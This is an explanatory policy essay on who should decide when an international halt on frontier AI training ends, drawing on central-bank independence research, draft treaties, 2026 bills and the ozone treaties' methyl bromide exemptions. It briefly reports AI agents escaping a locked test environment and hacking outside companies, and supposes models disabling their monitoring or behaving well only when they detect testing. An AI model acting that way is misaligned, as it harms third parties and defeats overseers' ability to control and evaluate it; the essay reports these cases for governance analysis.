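# Delegating the decision to resume frontier AI training to an independent expert body

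## What a halt on frontier AI training is, and what it means to delegate its end

Frontier AI training is the training of AI systems at or beyond the most capable level anyone has reached. A halt is an international agreement to stop it. No such halt is in force as of December 2026. If governments did agree on one, they would later have to decide when training may start again. Some proposals would give this decision to an independent body of scientists and engineers. Others would keep it with governments, or share it between the two.

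### How a halt works

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, computers run text or other data through the model, compare its output with the right answer, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times. The work consists of simple additions and multiplications, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). A compute threshold is a limit on the total FLOP a developer may use to train one model.

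Suppose the limit is 10^24 FLOP, a one followed by 24 zeros. For ordinary language models, a common rule of thumb puts the total at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 1.6 trillion tokens of data would then need

6 × 10^11 × 1.6 × 10^12 = 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP,

which is just inside the limit. With twice the data, the developer would break it. An inspector can do the same sum from the hardware. If one advanced chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a thousand such chips reach 10^24 in about 29 days.

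Compute appeals to treaty drafters because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. Large training runs are also hard to hide. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) notes that frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but warns that this could change. However, compute is only a proxy for danger. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same number of operations, so a fixed limit permits stronger models every year. A limit of 10^24 operations, which developers first passed in the early 2020s, would be well below today's frontier and leave some margin for better methods.

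Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors a halt. They define a halt as a global moratorium that lasts until the field has justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. The definition therefore includes the condition for ending the halt, which they think could take decades of research to meet. They distinguish the halt from an "Off Switch", their term for the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let the world impose one on demand. They concede that a halt delays the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy.

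Those costs are one reason to settle the exit in advance. Another is that a halt with no agreed exit can end only through new negotiation or violation, and each state must guess which will come first. Treaty drafters have a few exits to choose from. A halt can expire on a fixed date, which requires no judgment about risk. It can last until governments vote to lift it. Or the treaty can contain a relaxation condition, a test written in advance that developers or their models must pass before the limit rises. Somebody still has to decide when the condition has been met, even though it sounds more objective than a vote. The superintelligence statement of October 2025, whose text appears in CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, made scientific consensus and public support its conditions but did not say who would judge whether they had been met.

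### Four questions inside one decision

"Who decides when training resumes?" is really four questions, and people who argue about it are often answering different ones.

A relaxation condition might, for example, let the limit rise once models trained just below it try to disable their monitoring in fewer than one in 10,000 tests. Somebody has to measure the risk by running the tests and reporting the rate. Somebody also has to choose one in 10,000 rather than one in a hundred or one in a million. Test results can't determine that number, because it depends on how much danger people will accept in return for what AI might bring them. If the evaluators then report a rate of one in 12,000, somebody must declare that the condition has been met. This takes judgment. The tests may have been unrealistic, or the models may have behaved well because they detected that they were being tested. The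 treaty may also let somebody overrule the declaration, such as a council of governments that believes the evaluators made a mistake or that the world has changed since it wrote the condition.

One institution could do all of this, or four could share it. Advocates of "letting the experts decide" may mean only that experts should run the tests, which hardly anyone disputes. Or they may be making the much larger claim that experts should choose the acceptable level of danger for everyone else.

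### A ladder of delegation

States delegate when they authorize a body to act in their place, within limits they set. For example, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a draft halt treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, provides for an international agency that can authorize AI development. The table shows five degrees of delegation, using the example of a halt with a limit of 10^24 FLOP and a proposal to raise it to 10^25.

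| What the expert body does | Example | If governments then do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| It reports | The body publishes its test results and takes no view on the limit | The limit stays at 10^24 |
| It recommends | The body advises governments to raise the limit, and they vote on the advice | The limit stays at 10^24 |
| Its recommendation stands unless rejected | The body recommends the higher limit, and governments have 90 days to vote it down | The limit rises on day 91 |
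| It decides and can be overruled | The body raises the limit at once, and a two-thirds vote of governments can restore the old one | The limit has already risen and stays there |
| It decides finally | The body raises the limit, and governments can reverse this only by amending or leaving the treaty | The limit has already risen and stays there |

The right-hand column matters most in practice, since governments that disagree with one another tend to do nothing. If the body can only make recommendations, a majority of governments must agree to act on them, but if its recommendations stand unless rejected, the objectors need the majority. The two rules can therefore produce opposite outcomes even with the same experts and the same evidence.

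For AI, there is a large difference between a recommendation that governments can reject and a decision that they can overrule, because it affects when training can begin. With a recommendation, nobody can start training until the 90 days have passed. If the body makes the decision itself, a developer can start that day and may finish within weeks. Governments could still vote to restore the old limit, but any model already trained would continue to exist.

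The last two rows involve binding authority, which is the power to make a decision that takes legal effect without further consent from the states it binds. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI belongs in the first row. A treaty could also make a finding of "not yet safe" final but send a finding of "safe" to governments for a vote.

### What makes a body independent

A body's independence is separate from its power. A panel that only publishes reports can be fully independent, while a minister may be able to dismiss at will the members of a panel that makes the final decision. Four arrangements largely determine how independent a body is.

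If the governments that host the leading AI companies appoint every member of a panel, other states will doubt its findings from the start. Tenure is the length of a member's term and whether it can be renewed. A member who hopes for reappointment has a reason to please the people who will decide on it. Whoever can cut the panel's budget can stop its testing without disputing any of its results. Independence is strongest when members can be removed only for misconduct or incapacity, and weakest when they can be removed for reaching an unwelcome verdict.

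All four apply to companies as well as governments. A panel that is funded by fees from AI developers, or that uses computers they lend it, depends on them even if no government ever instructs it.

### Where matters stand in December 2026

The public argument about slowing AI development moved quickly in 2026. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, became the first leading developer to explicitly call for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing on June 4. It disclosed at the same time that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. On July 21, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

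A week later, employees of rival AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI that automates AI research could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They wrote that competition pressures each company and country not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools, not that any company slow down yet. An early version listed 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that the many signatories he had talked to did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

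Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some frontier development after the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic also paused some training, as Nolan reported on September 2 in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). These pauses were voluntary, and a company that pauses voluntarily also decides for itself when to resume, so a single firm answers all four of the questions above.

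In mid-September the heads of the companies joined in. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek coordination with authoritarian states. Martin reports in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that within a day the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with the call to slow down.

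Pacing in this sense is much less than a halt, and Amodei wrote that it does not mean halting model training. Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, attributes the preference for pacing to a fatalism in the industry. On this view, someone will eventually build the technology anyway, so an indefinite pause looks impractical and slowing development somewhat looks like the most one can hope for. Amodei's plan also separates measurement from standard-setting. Outside evaluators would check what companies do, while companies, with help from governments, would decide how much safety is enough. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticized the companies' role in setting standards, asking whether an industry competing for market share should be allowed to police itself.

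Governments have so far responded with talks and voluntary commitments. In the US Congress, Gottheimer (2026) endorsed the employees' statement and called for mandatory rules, and Sanders (2026) wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their companies were losing control of the technology. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), from the lead sponsors of three state AI laws, described the summer's incidents as a warning shot. The White House took a lighter approach with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page pact that President Donald Trump and six companies signed on September 29. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Trump called the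 pact "morally binding". Elsewhere, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White) found policymakers divided over how to respond.

Any halt would need China as well as the United States. Shortly before Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in September, *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (Campbell, 2026) called a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely. The two governments didn't reach one, but they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for communicating about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had said which incidents the channel should be used for. In November, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*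 (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how this will work.

The most recent step came from a company, Anthropic. On November 30 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and set out principles for a law that would include a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Anthropic will meanwhile wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable successors. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, the proposed law would require 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days wholly inadequate and compares the industry to a driver near a cliff in thick fog, who ought to stop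 the car. A waiting period like Anthropic's ends on a set date regardless of what anyone has learned, so nobody has to declare that it is safe to continue. An international halt with a relaxation condition would need someone to make that judgment, and there are three main positions on who it should be.

The first would give an expert body binding authority over the decision to resume training. Governments would write the conditions for relaxing the halt into the treaty, and the body would decide whether developers had met them.

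The second would have experts measure the risk and publish recommendations, and would leave governments to decide whether to raise the limit.

The third would split authority over the decision between experts and governments. In one version, the limit could rise only after experts found that the conditions were met and governments voted to go ahead.

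## The case for giving experts the final decision

The stronger argument for giving experts the final decision is that it makes a government's promises more credible. A government can sincerely promise to resume frontier training only when the risk is low, and still have good reason to break that promise a few years later. Other governments can foresee this, so they may refuse to halt in the first place. If an outside body makes the decision, the promise depends less on what the government will want later. The argument from expertise is weaker. AI researchers probably know more than ministers about how AI systems fail, but governments can hire and consult them without letting them decide.

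### Why a promise to wait is hard to believe

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The plan that is best today is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build houses there, so it announces that it won't pay for dams. People know that it will build the dams anyway once enough houses are standing, so they build the houses. The announcement fails even though the government is neither selfish nor forgetful, because everyone can work out what it will do next.

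Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, worked through the same problem for inflation. Workers and firms set wages according to the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labor becomes cheaper for a while and employment goes up, which tempts the government to create a surprise. With illustrative numbers, the government's loss in their model is

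L = ½π² − 4(π − πᵉ),

where π is actual inflation in percent and πᵉ is the inflation people expected. The first term is the cost of inflation, and the second is the gain from surprising people. Whatever people expect, the government does best by choosing 4% inflation. If they expected zero, it gains (L = 8 − 16 = −8). But people can do this sum too, so they expect 4%, the surprise disappears, and the loss is 8. With zero inflation and no surprise it would have been 0. A government that remains free to choose can't get that better result just by promising it.

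A halt on AI training creates a similar temptation. While every country is training, one more month of work gains a country little over its rivals. Once the rivals stop, the first country to restart gets a lead, so the better a halt works, the more a state can gain by leaving it early. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A rival government that heard this would have to ask how long the United States would keep to a halt.

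Reputation can help a government keep its promises. Barro and Gordon showed that a government may keep inflation down if it expects people to stop believing it after one broken promise. But this works only if the government cares about being believed later, and a state that expects an AI lead to settle the contest for good has no reason to.

AI companies have already made promises of this kind. A September press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, lists three of them. Anthropic committed in 2023 to pause scaling or delay releases if its safeguards were inadequate for its models, and in 2025 Meta and OpenAI described conditions under which they would stop development. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in the summer of 2026, so the release is too harsh in saying that none of the three has taken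 meaningful steps to keep its promise. However, each company made its promise when keeping it required little sacrifice, and each kept the right to decide when the promise applied.

### The same evidence, two decisions

Suppose that resuming training brings a benefit B, and that with probability p it causes a catastrophe with loss C. Resuming is worthwhile if

B > p × C.

With B = 1 and C = 100, the break-even risk is 1%. Suppose a government would gain 2 more by resuming before an election, because voters would reward it for taking the lead in AI. This extra gain doesn't benefit the world as a whole, because when one country takes the lead, others fall behind. But the government counts its benefit as 3, so it accepts a risk of up to 3%.

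If evaluators then estimate the risk at 2%, the two calculations give opposite answers:

- for the world, 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1, so training should stay halted;
- for the government, 3 − 0.02 × 100 = +1, so training should resume.

Both sides use the same estimate of the risk, so better testing wouldn't resolve their disagreement. Expert advice wouldn't either, because the government can accept all of it and still resume training.

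A government's willingness to resume training earlier than it promised can discourage other states from halting. Suppose the risk begins at 5% and safety research lowers it by one percentage point a year. The government promises to wait until the risk reaches 1%, which takes four years, but it will be ready to resume at 3%, after two. A rival that foresees this will expect to give up two years of progress and then fall behind. It may decide not to halt at all, even if it would have gladly joined a halt that was sure to last four years.

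The example makes delegation look easier than it is. It assumes that everyone accepts the values of B and C and that the estimate of p is sound. A panel with no election to win would ignore the extra 2, but it could still be badly wrong about the risk.

### Choosing someone who doesn't share the temptation

In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) proposed that society address the inflation problem by appointing a "conservative central banker", someone who dislikes inflation more than society does. People expect less inflation under such a banker, and their lower expectations reduce actual inflation. Rogoff also found that the banker shouldn't care only about inflation, because such a banker would respond badly when a shock such as an oil crisis put people out of work.

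The same caution applies to AI. A panel that treated the loss from a catastrophe as 200 instead of 100 would resume training only if the risk were below 0.5%. At a risk of 0.7%, it would keep the halt in place although the world would gain 0.3 by ending it. Extra caution makes sense if the panel's members feel some of the same pressure as governments, because it offsets that pressure. If they have no stake in who leads, the extra caution only delays the benefits of AI.

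Majone (2001), in *Two Logics of Delegation*, distinguished agents from trustees. An agent saves its principal time, as when a ministry has an office process permits, and is expected to decide as the principal would. A trustee makes its principal's commitments credible, which it can do only if it is free to decide differently. A government that can instruct a trustee or dismiss it at will turns it back into an agent and loses that credibility. If an expert panel decides when a training halt ends, this counts against letting governments overrule it by a simple majority.

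The trustee doesn't have to choose the goal. Debelle and Fischer's *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (1994) distinguishes goal independence, the freedom to choose the target, from instrument independence, the freedom to choose how to reach it. The British government, for example, sets the inflation target, currently 2%, and the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. Governments that agreed to a halt could similarly set a limit on acceptable risk in the treaty and let the panel decide when developers had met it. This is the most defensible form of the argument, because it leaves the value judgment to governments.

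The argument so far supports only a power to block resumption, which would be enough to stop the government in the example from resuming too early. The reason for also letting the panel end the halt is that some states will fear it might never end. Governments can leave a ban in place for their own reasons, as members of the International Whaling Commission did when they declined to use the catch-setting procedure their scientists had designed. A state that expects to benefit greatly from AI might join only if someone other than a rival can declare the halt over.

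McCallum (1995) objected, in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence*, that delegation only moves the problem. A government that can't be trusted to keep inflation low can't be trusted to leave its central bank alone either. Likewise, a state that wants to resume training can defy the panel or withdraw from the treaty. The best reply is that delegation makes a broken promise easier to recognize. If each government judges for itself whether the conditions have been met, one that resumes early can claim they have, and others will struggle to prove otherwise. If a government resumes after the panel has refused, everyone knows it has broken the agreement. Other states can then respond, if they have the means, so delegation makes defection riskier but can't prevent it.

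### The evidence from central banks

Central banks are the best-studied case of governments handing over a decision they didn't trust themselves to make. In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, Alesina and Summers (1993) compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988, scoring each central bank's independence mainly from the laws that governed it. Inflation averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, and about 8% in New Zealand and Spain, which had the least independent ones. Independence showed no clear relation to growth or unemployment, so low inflation did not seem to do lasting harm to either.

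A correlation between central bank independence and low inflation across sixteen countries doesn't show that one caused the other. Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, argued that countries with strong financial sectors that dislike inflation tend to get both. He built a measure of this opposition to inflation, and once he controlled for it, independence no longer predicted inflation. If Posen is right, a treaty that sets up an independent panel will achieve little unless powerful groups in each country already want the halt to last.

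In *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?*, Campillo and Miron (1997) also found that the legal independence of a country's central bank did little to explain its inflation. They studied about 60 countries between 1973 and 1994, and found that openness to trade and the government's need for revenue helped explain the differences.

Later research covered more countries and compared the same country before and after legal reforms. In *More Effective than We Thought*, Garriga and Rodriguez (2020) studied 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that greater legal independence for central banks was associated with lower inflation. The relationship was stronger in more democratic countries but also held in undemocratic ones. In *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*, Klomp and de Haan (2010) pooled the results of 59 studies and found some effect even after correcting for journals'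 preference for studies that reported one.

The effect of central bank independence seems to depend on whether a government has to respect its own laws. *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson, Querubín and colleagues, 2008) compared countries before and after reforms and found that independence reduced inflation most where constraints on politicians were of middling strength. Where constraints were weak, governments could ignore the new law, and where they were strong, policy was usually sound already. This is a problem for a resumption panel, because a treaty only weakly constrains the most powerful states. Even in the United States, where laws are strong, presidents have put pressure on the Federal Reserve.

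None of these studies directly measured whether people believed the promise, which matters most for a halt. *Does Inflation Targeting Anchor Long-Run Inflation Expectations?* (Gürkaynak, Levin and Swanson, 2010) came closer by using bond prices to infer what investors expected inflation to be many years ahead. Ordinary economic news moved those expectations in Britain before the Bank of England became independent in 1997, but hardly did afterward. Other things changed in Britain in those years too, but the pattern is what one would expect if investors had come to believe that inflation would stay near its target whatever happened in the meantime.

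This research suggests that delegation can make a promise more believable in countries where law already restrains those in power, although economists still dispute how much of the effect comes from the delegation itself.

### Where a resumption panel would differ

Anyone can check whether a central bank is meeting its inflation target, because statistical offices publish the figures every month. If inflation stays far from the target, the public knows that the bank has failed. Nobody can observe the probability of an AI catastrophe, so a panel would have to infer it from tests, incidents and theory. If training resumed after a halt and no disaster followed, that wouldn't prove the risk had been low, because a 2% risk leads to no disaster 49 times in 50.

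Defenders can rightly reply that a government would face the same uncertainty, so the lack of a clear target is no reason to prefer governments. But the public tolerates independent central banks partly because it can see how well they are performing, and it could not check a resumption panel in the same way. The panel would have to earn trust by publishing its reasoning and test results, which is a weaker safeguard than a monthly inflation figure.

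Central banks also learn from frequent feedback. The Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and the Bank of England each hold eight scheduled interest-rate meetings a year. A resumption panel might make only a handful of decisions in its lifetime. It could get more feedback by raising the limit in small steps, for example from 10^24 operations to 3 × 10^24, and testing the new models before going further. These tests would reveal gradual trends but would help less if a dangerous ability appeared suddenly.

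Monetary mistakes are usually reversible. US inflation reached 9.1% in June 2022, after the Federal Reserve had waited too long to raise interest rates. The delay hurt many people, but the Fed then raised rates steeply, and a year later inflation was about 3%. A panel that lets training resume too early may be unable to correct its mistake, since developers can copy a finished model and the model might cause harm before anyone can stop it.

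Defenders of delegation argue that the decision is too grave to leave to elected leaders, because short-term politics encourages an early restart. Resuming a year too early may cause a permanent loss, while waiting a year too long loses only a year of benefits. Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, made a related argument in *Is Government Too Political?* (1997). He defended central bank independence on the grounds that monetary policy is technical, its effects take a long time to appear, and the pain of fighting inflation comes before the benefit. A halt fits this description even better, because politicians win no votes for averting a catastrophe.

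The analogy with central banks is weakest on legislative control. An independent central bank gets its power from a national legislature that can take it back. Congress, for example, created the Federal Reserve and can change its mandate or abolish it by ordinary law. No world parliament could do this for a resumption panel, and amending a treaty usually requires the consent of many states, any of which might refuse because it likes the panel's latest decision. Defenders could propose that governments review the acceptable level of risk every five years, with any change taking effect only a year or two later. The delay would keep a government from rewriting the rule to suit the decision at hand. But it would also bind governments for a time to a rule they had come to regard as wrong, which is a lot to ask for a decision this important.

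### How close the AI proposals come

A 2025 opinion piece in the South China Morning Post proposed something close to binding expert judgment. The United States and China would sign a treaty that restricted AI development only when models came close to posing global threats. A worldwide network of AI safety institutes, expanded to include China, would decide whether a model was safe, and states would use their control over computing power to make developers cooperate. The piece justifies the treaty much as above, on the grounds that each country fears that regulating alone would give the other an advantage. However, most existing institutes belong to national governments, so their staff, even if they are excellent scientists, are agents in Majone's terms. The proposal also doesn't explain what would happen if the American and Chinese institutes disagreed.

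Amodei's plan in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, modeled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, keeps the decision with government. Qualified outside testers would examine models above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model's release based on the results. Amodei wants safeguards against political favoritism in these decisions, but he would limit the government's power rather than transfer it to experts. His rule also applies to release, when the developer has already trained the model, while an agreement to halt training has to act earlier.

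The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is further from delegation than it looks. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced AI development until the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would begin at once and cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build advanced AI. Roll Call reported that they would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release.

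*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, describes a cabinet-level agency whose board of AI experts would only advise it. A president can dismiss the head of a cabinet department, so the president would have great influence over when the pause ended. A president who wanted to resume quickly could fill the posts and approve lax rules, while one who wanted a longer pause could leave posts empty. Neither would have to show that the risk had changed, because the pause depends on the state of the regulator, not the technology. This arrangement gives little protection against the temptation in the worked example.

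The bill's permanent prohibitions would bind governments more tightly. They cover superintelligence and any system with one or more of six "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical reading of the text, notes that the first trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors have said that current models can automate research. On that reading, companies could not go back to building today's most capable systems after the pause unless they removed the trait or Congress changed the law. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which might allow developers to resume. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Casar now wants to begin with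 a narrower ban on AI that improves AI.

Sanders had taken a different approach in March with another U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers, although developers could keep training models in existing ones. The moratorium would end only after Congress passed laws meeting a list of conditions, and one of those laws would have to end it expressly. The conditions include federal approval of AI products before release, protection for workers who might lose their jobs, and the right of local communities to reject a data center. The energy secretary would report to Congress every quarter but couldn't lift the moratorium.

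The bill's findings quote the October 2025 superintelligence statement, including its demand for "broad scientific consensus". Yet no scientific body has a role in ending the moratorium, and several of the conditions for ending it, such as union jobs and stable electricity bills, aren't scientific questions. Elected representatives would decide whether the country had received enough in return for letting construction resume. This has democratic appeal, and because Congress is slow to pass laws, the moratorium might last for years.

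The bill would still be a weak promise to other countries, because one Congress can't bind the next. A later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions. The bill would prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI to any country without comparable laws, which would give foreign governments a reason to pass such laws but no assurance that the United States will keep its own.

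## The case for experts who advise and governments that decide

Governments would have to enforce a halt on frontier training, pay for it and answer for the results. A panel of scientists can't enter a data center without a state's permission or punish a company that violates the halt. If the panel extended the halt and the economy suffered, or ended it and a disaster followed, people would blame their governments for the panel's decision.

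Resuming would also shift jobs, wealth and military power between countries, and voters can at least remove a government that weighs these effects badly against the risk of catastrophe. This argument works better within a democracy than between states. The American and Chinese governments would have the most say over a halt, and most of the people affected can't vote either of them out.

Control also affects who joins. Suppose a state values a lasting halt at 10, but sees a 20% chance that a panel with binding authority will one day overrule it on something important, at a cost of 60. Joining is then worth

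10 − 0.2 × 60 = −2,

so the state stays out. If the panel only advises, the state avoids that cost, although the halt becomes less reliable because other governments can give in to the temptation to restart. If this weaker halt is worth 4, the state joins. But if the chance of being overruled were only 5%, binding authority would be worth 10 − 0.05 × 60 = 7, and the state would prefer it. The argument therefore depends on how often governments expect to disagree with the experts.

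Governments may also listen more readily to advice that can't bind them. If a panel's finding raised the limit automatically, every government would have a reason to fight over its wording and over who sat on the panel. Governments that can reject a finding have less reason to interfere with what scientists write. Even advice provokes some of this fighting. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for developing countries at the United Nations, says that the UN climate panel's reports take six to seven years to produce, and that getting governments to approve their summaries has become harder as climate change has become more political.

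### Finke's proposal for an exit

The most detailed treatment of how a halt might end is a July 2026 workshop paper. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that China and the NATO countries have agreed to a compute threshold and can't remotely shut down one another's chips. A state that broke the agreement would mainly suffer damage to its reputation. Finke found that none of the earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, climate and ozone specified what would count as achieving its purpose. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied state could leave.

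Finke judges a relaxation condition by four ranked tests. The first is accuracy, which means the condition is met only when the risk really has fallen, even if companies work hard to satisfy it on paper. The second is sovereignty, which means each state has a plausible way out if its view of AI changes. The third is verifiability, which means all the signatories can agree on whether the condition has been met. The fourth is precedent in treaties that worked.

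No condition does well on all four criteria. A fixed end date is easy to verify and has good precedent, but it is inaccurate, because reaching the date doesn't show that the risk has fallen, and developers could spend the last months preparing to restart. A condition based on progress in safety research and in society's readiness for AI is the most accurate but has little precedent.

Somebody would have to judge that progress, and Finke considers a council of AI safety experts whose approval the treaty would require. The signatories might ask it how likely AI is to cause human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. Finke expects states to resist this for two reasons. A government might weigh the dangers differently from the council, for example caring more about mass unemployment and less about AI systems escaping control. Or it might agree with the council about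 the dangers but be more or less cautious. Either way, it would see the council as a limit on its sovereignty and be less likely to sign.

A narrower question would leave less room for such disagreements. The council could judge whether developers had solved a problem that governments named in advance, such as building a capable model that resists attempts to make it produce harmful output. But Finke's own example shows how unreliable such a test can be. In one trial, paid testers spent 3,000 hours attacking an AI system, and none got harmful output on all ten test cases. In a later challenge open to the public, several people did within five days.

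Finke's recommendation gives governments control over the conditions:

1. The agreement runs for five years, and the signatories use that time to set up an organization that will propose relaxation conditions.
2. The conditions must cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption.
3. The signatories decide whether to accept the conditions. Finke wants their consent because an organization acting alone might be too lax or too strict for some of them.
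4. If they can't agree after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.

A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to complete a frontier data center.

Under this arrangement, the expert organization would do more than advise. Once governments had accepted the conditions, it would decide whether developers had met them, much as the Bank of England pursues an inflation target that the government sets.

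This arrangement is weakest when governments disagree. An extension requires agreement, so a state that wanted to resume could reject every proposed condition and wait for the five years to run out. Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen group of signatories could be enough, which would help if a small state refused to agree. It would help much less if the state were the United States or China, since the group would almost certainly have to include both.

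### How the ozone panels advise

Finke's idea of agreeing first and settling the details later comes from the ozone treaties. States promised in the Vienna Convention of 1985 to study the damage to the ozone layer, and two years later they agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit the chemicals responsible. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary of the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025), the ozone layer is now healing. The treaties are probably the best example of governments acting on scientific advice that they were free to ignore.

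Three panels advise the treaty's member states, which are called the parties. The Scientific Assessment Panel studies the ozone layer and the gases that destroy it. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies how additional ultraviolet light affects people, crops and ecosystems. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, helped by committees that specialize in particular uses, works out which substitutes exist and whether users can afford them. Some of its experts come from the industries concerned.

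After the panel publishes a report, delegates from all the parties discuss it at a mid-year working group. Governments, not the panel, then propose draft decisions. Delegates negotiate the text in smaller groups, and the annual Meeting of the Parties adopts it. The parties can tighten limits on a chemical the protocol already covers through an "adjustment", which takes effect automatically. To add a new chemical, they need an amendment, which states must ratify. So governments can act quickly on advice without giving the advisers a vote.

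### Methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil and stored food, but it also destroys ozone. Under the Montreal Protocol, developed countries had to stop producing and importing it by 2005, except for "critical" uses, and the protocol's parties decided on the exceptions every year. This is the closest parallel in the protocol's history to a decision to resume AI training, because a ban was already in force and the parties had to judge how much to allow.

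A country that wanted an exemption had to submit a request and prove its case to a committee of the technology panel. The criteria, quoted in EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, counted a use as critical only if losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market and growers had no feasible alternative. Under UNEP Ozone Secretariat rules, if the committee lacked information, it had to answer "unable to assess" and explain what was missing. A resumption panel could give the same answer instead of guessing.

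The committee met in April and late August 2006 to review 90 requests. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluations of 2006 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Matters* (2006) gives the amounts requested and recommended. The parties to the Montreal Protocol set the final amounts in *Decision XVIII/13* at their meeting in New Delhi that November.

| Request | Requested (tonnes) | Recommended (tonnes) | Granted (tonnes) |
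|---|---|---|---|
| United States, for 2008 | 6,415 | 4,339 | 5,356 |
| Japan, for 2008 | 590 | 444 | 444 |
| Australia, for 2008 | 51 | 39 | 47, plus up to 1.8 |
| European Community, additional amount for 2007 | 1,240 | 689 | 689 |

The Europeans and Japanese accepted large cuts that nobody could have forced on them, but the United States did not. The committee had recommended cutting the US request by 2,076 tonnes, and the parties restored 1,017 of those tonnes, about half.

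The main dispute was over how fast American growers could change their methods. For tomatoes, peppers, eggplants and southeastern strawberries, the committee assumed that a quarter of the use could switch to alternatives in 2008, because growers in Spain, Italy and Australia had switched almost completely in three to four years. Four of the 31 committee members present, all from one country, dissented anonymously. They argued that regulation had forced growers elsewhere to switch that quickly, and that the committee should accept a country's own timetable unless it had strong evidence against it.

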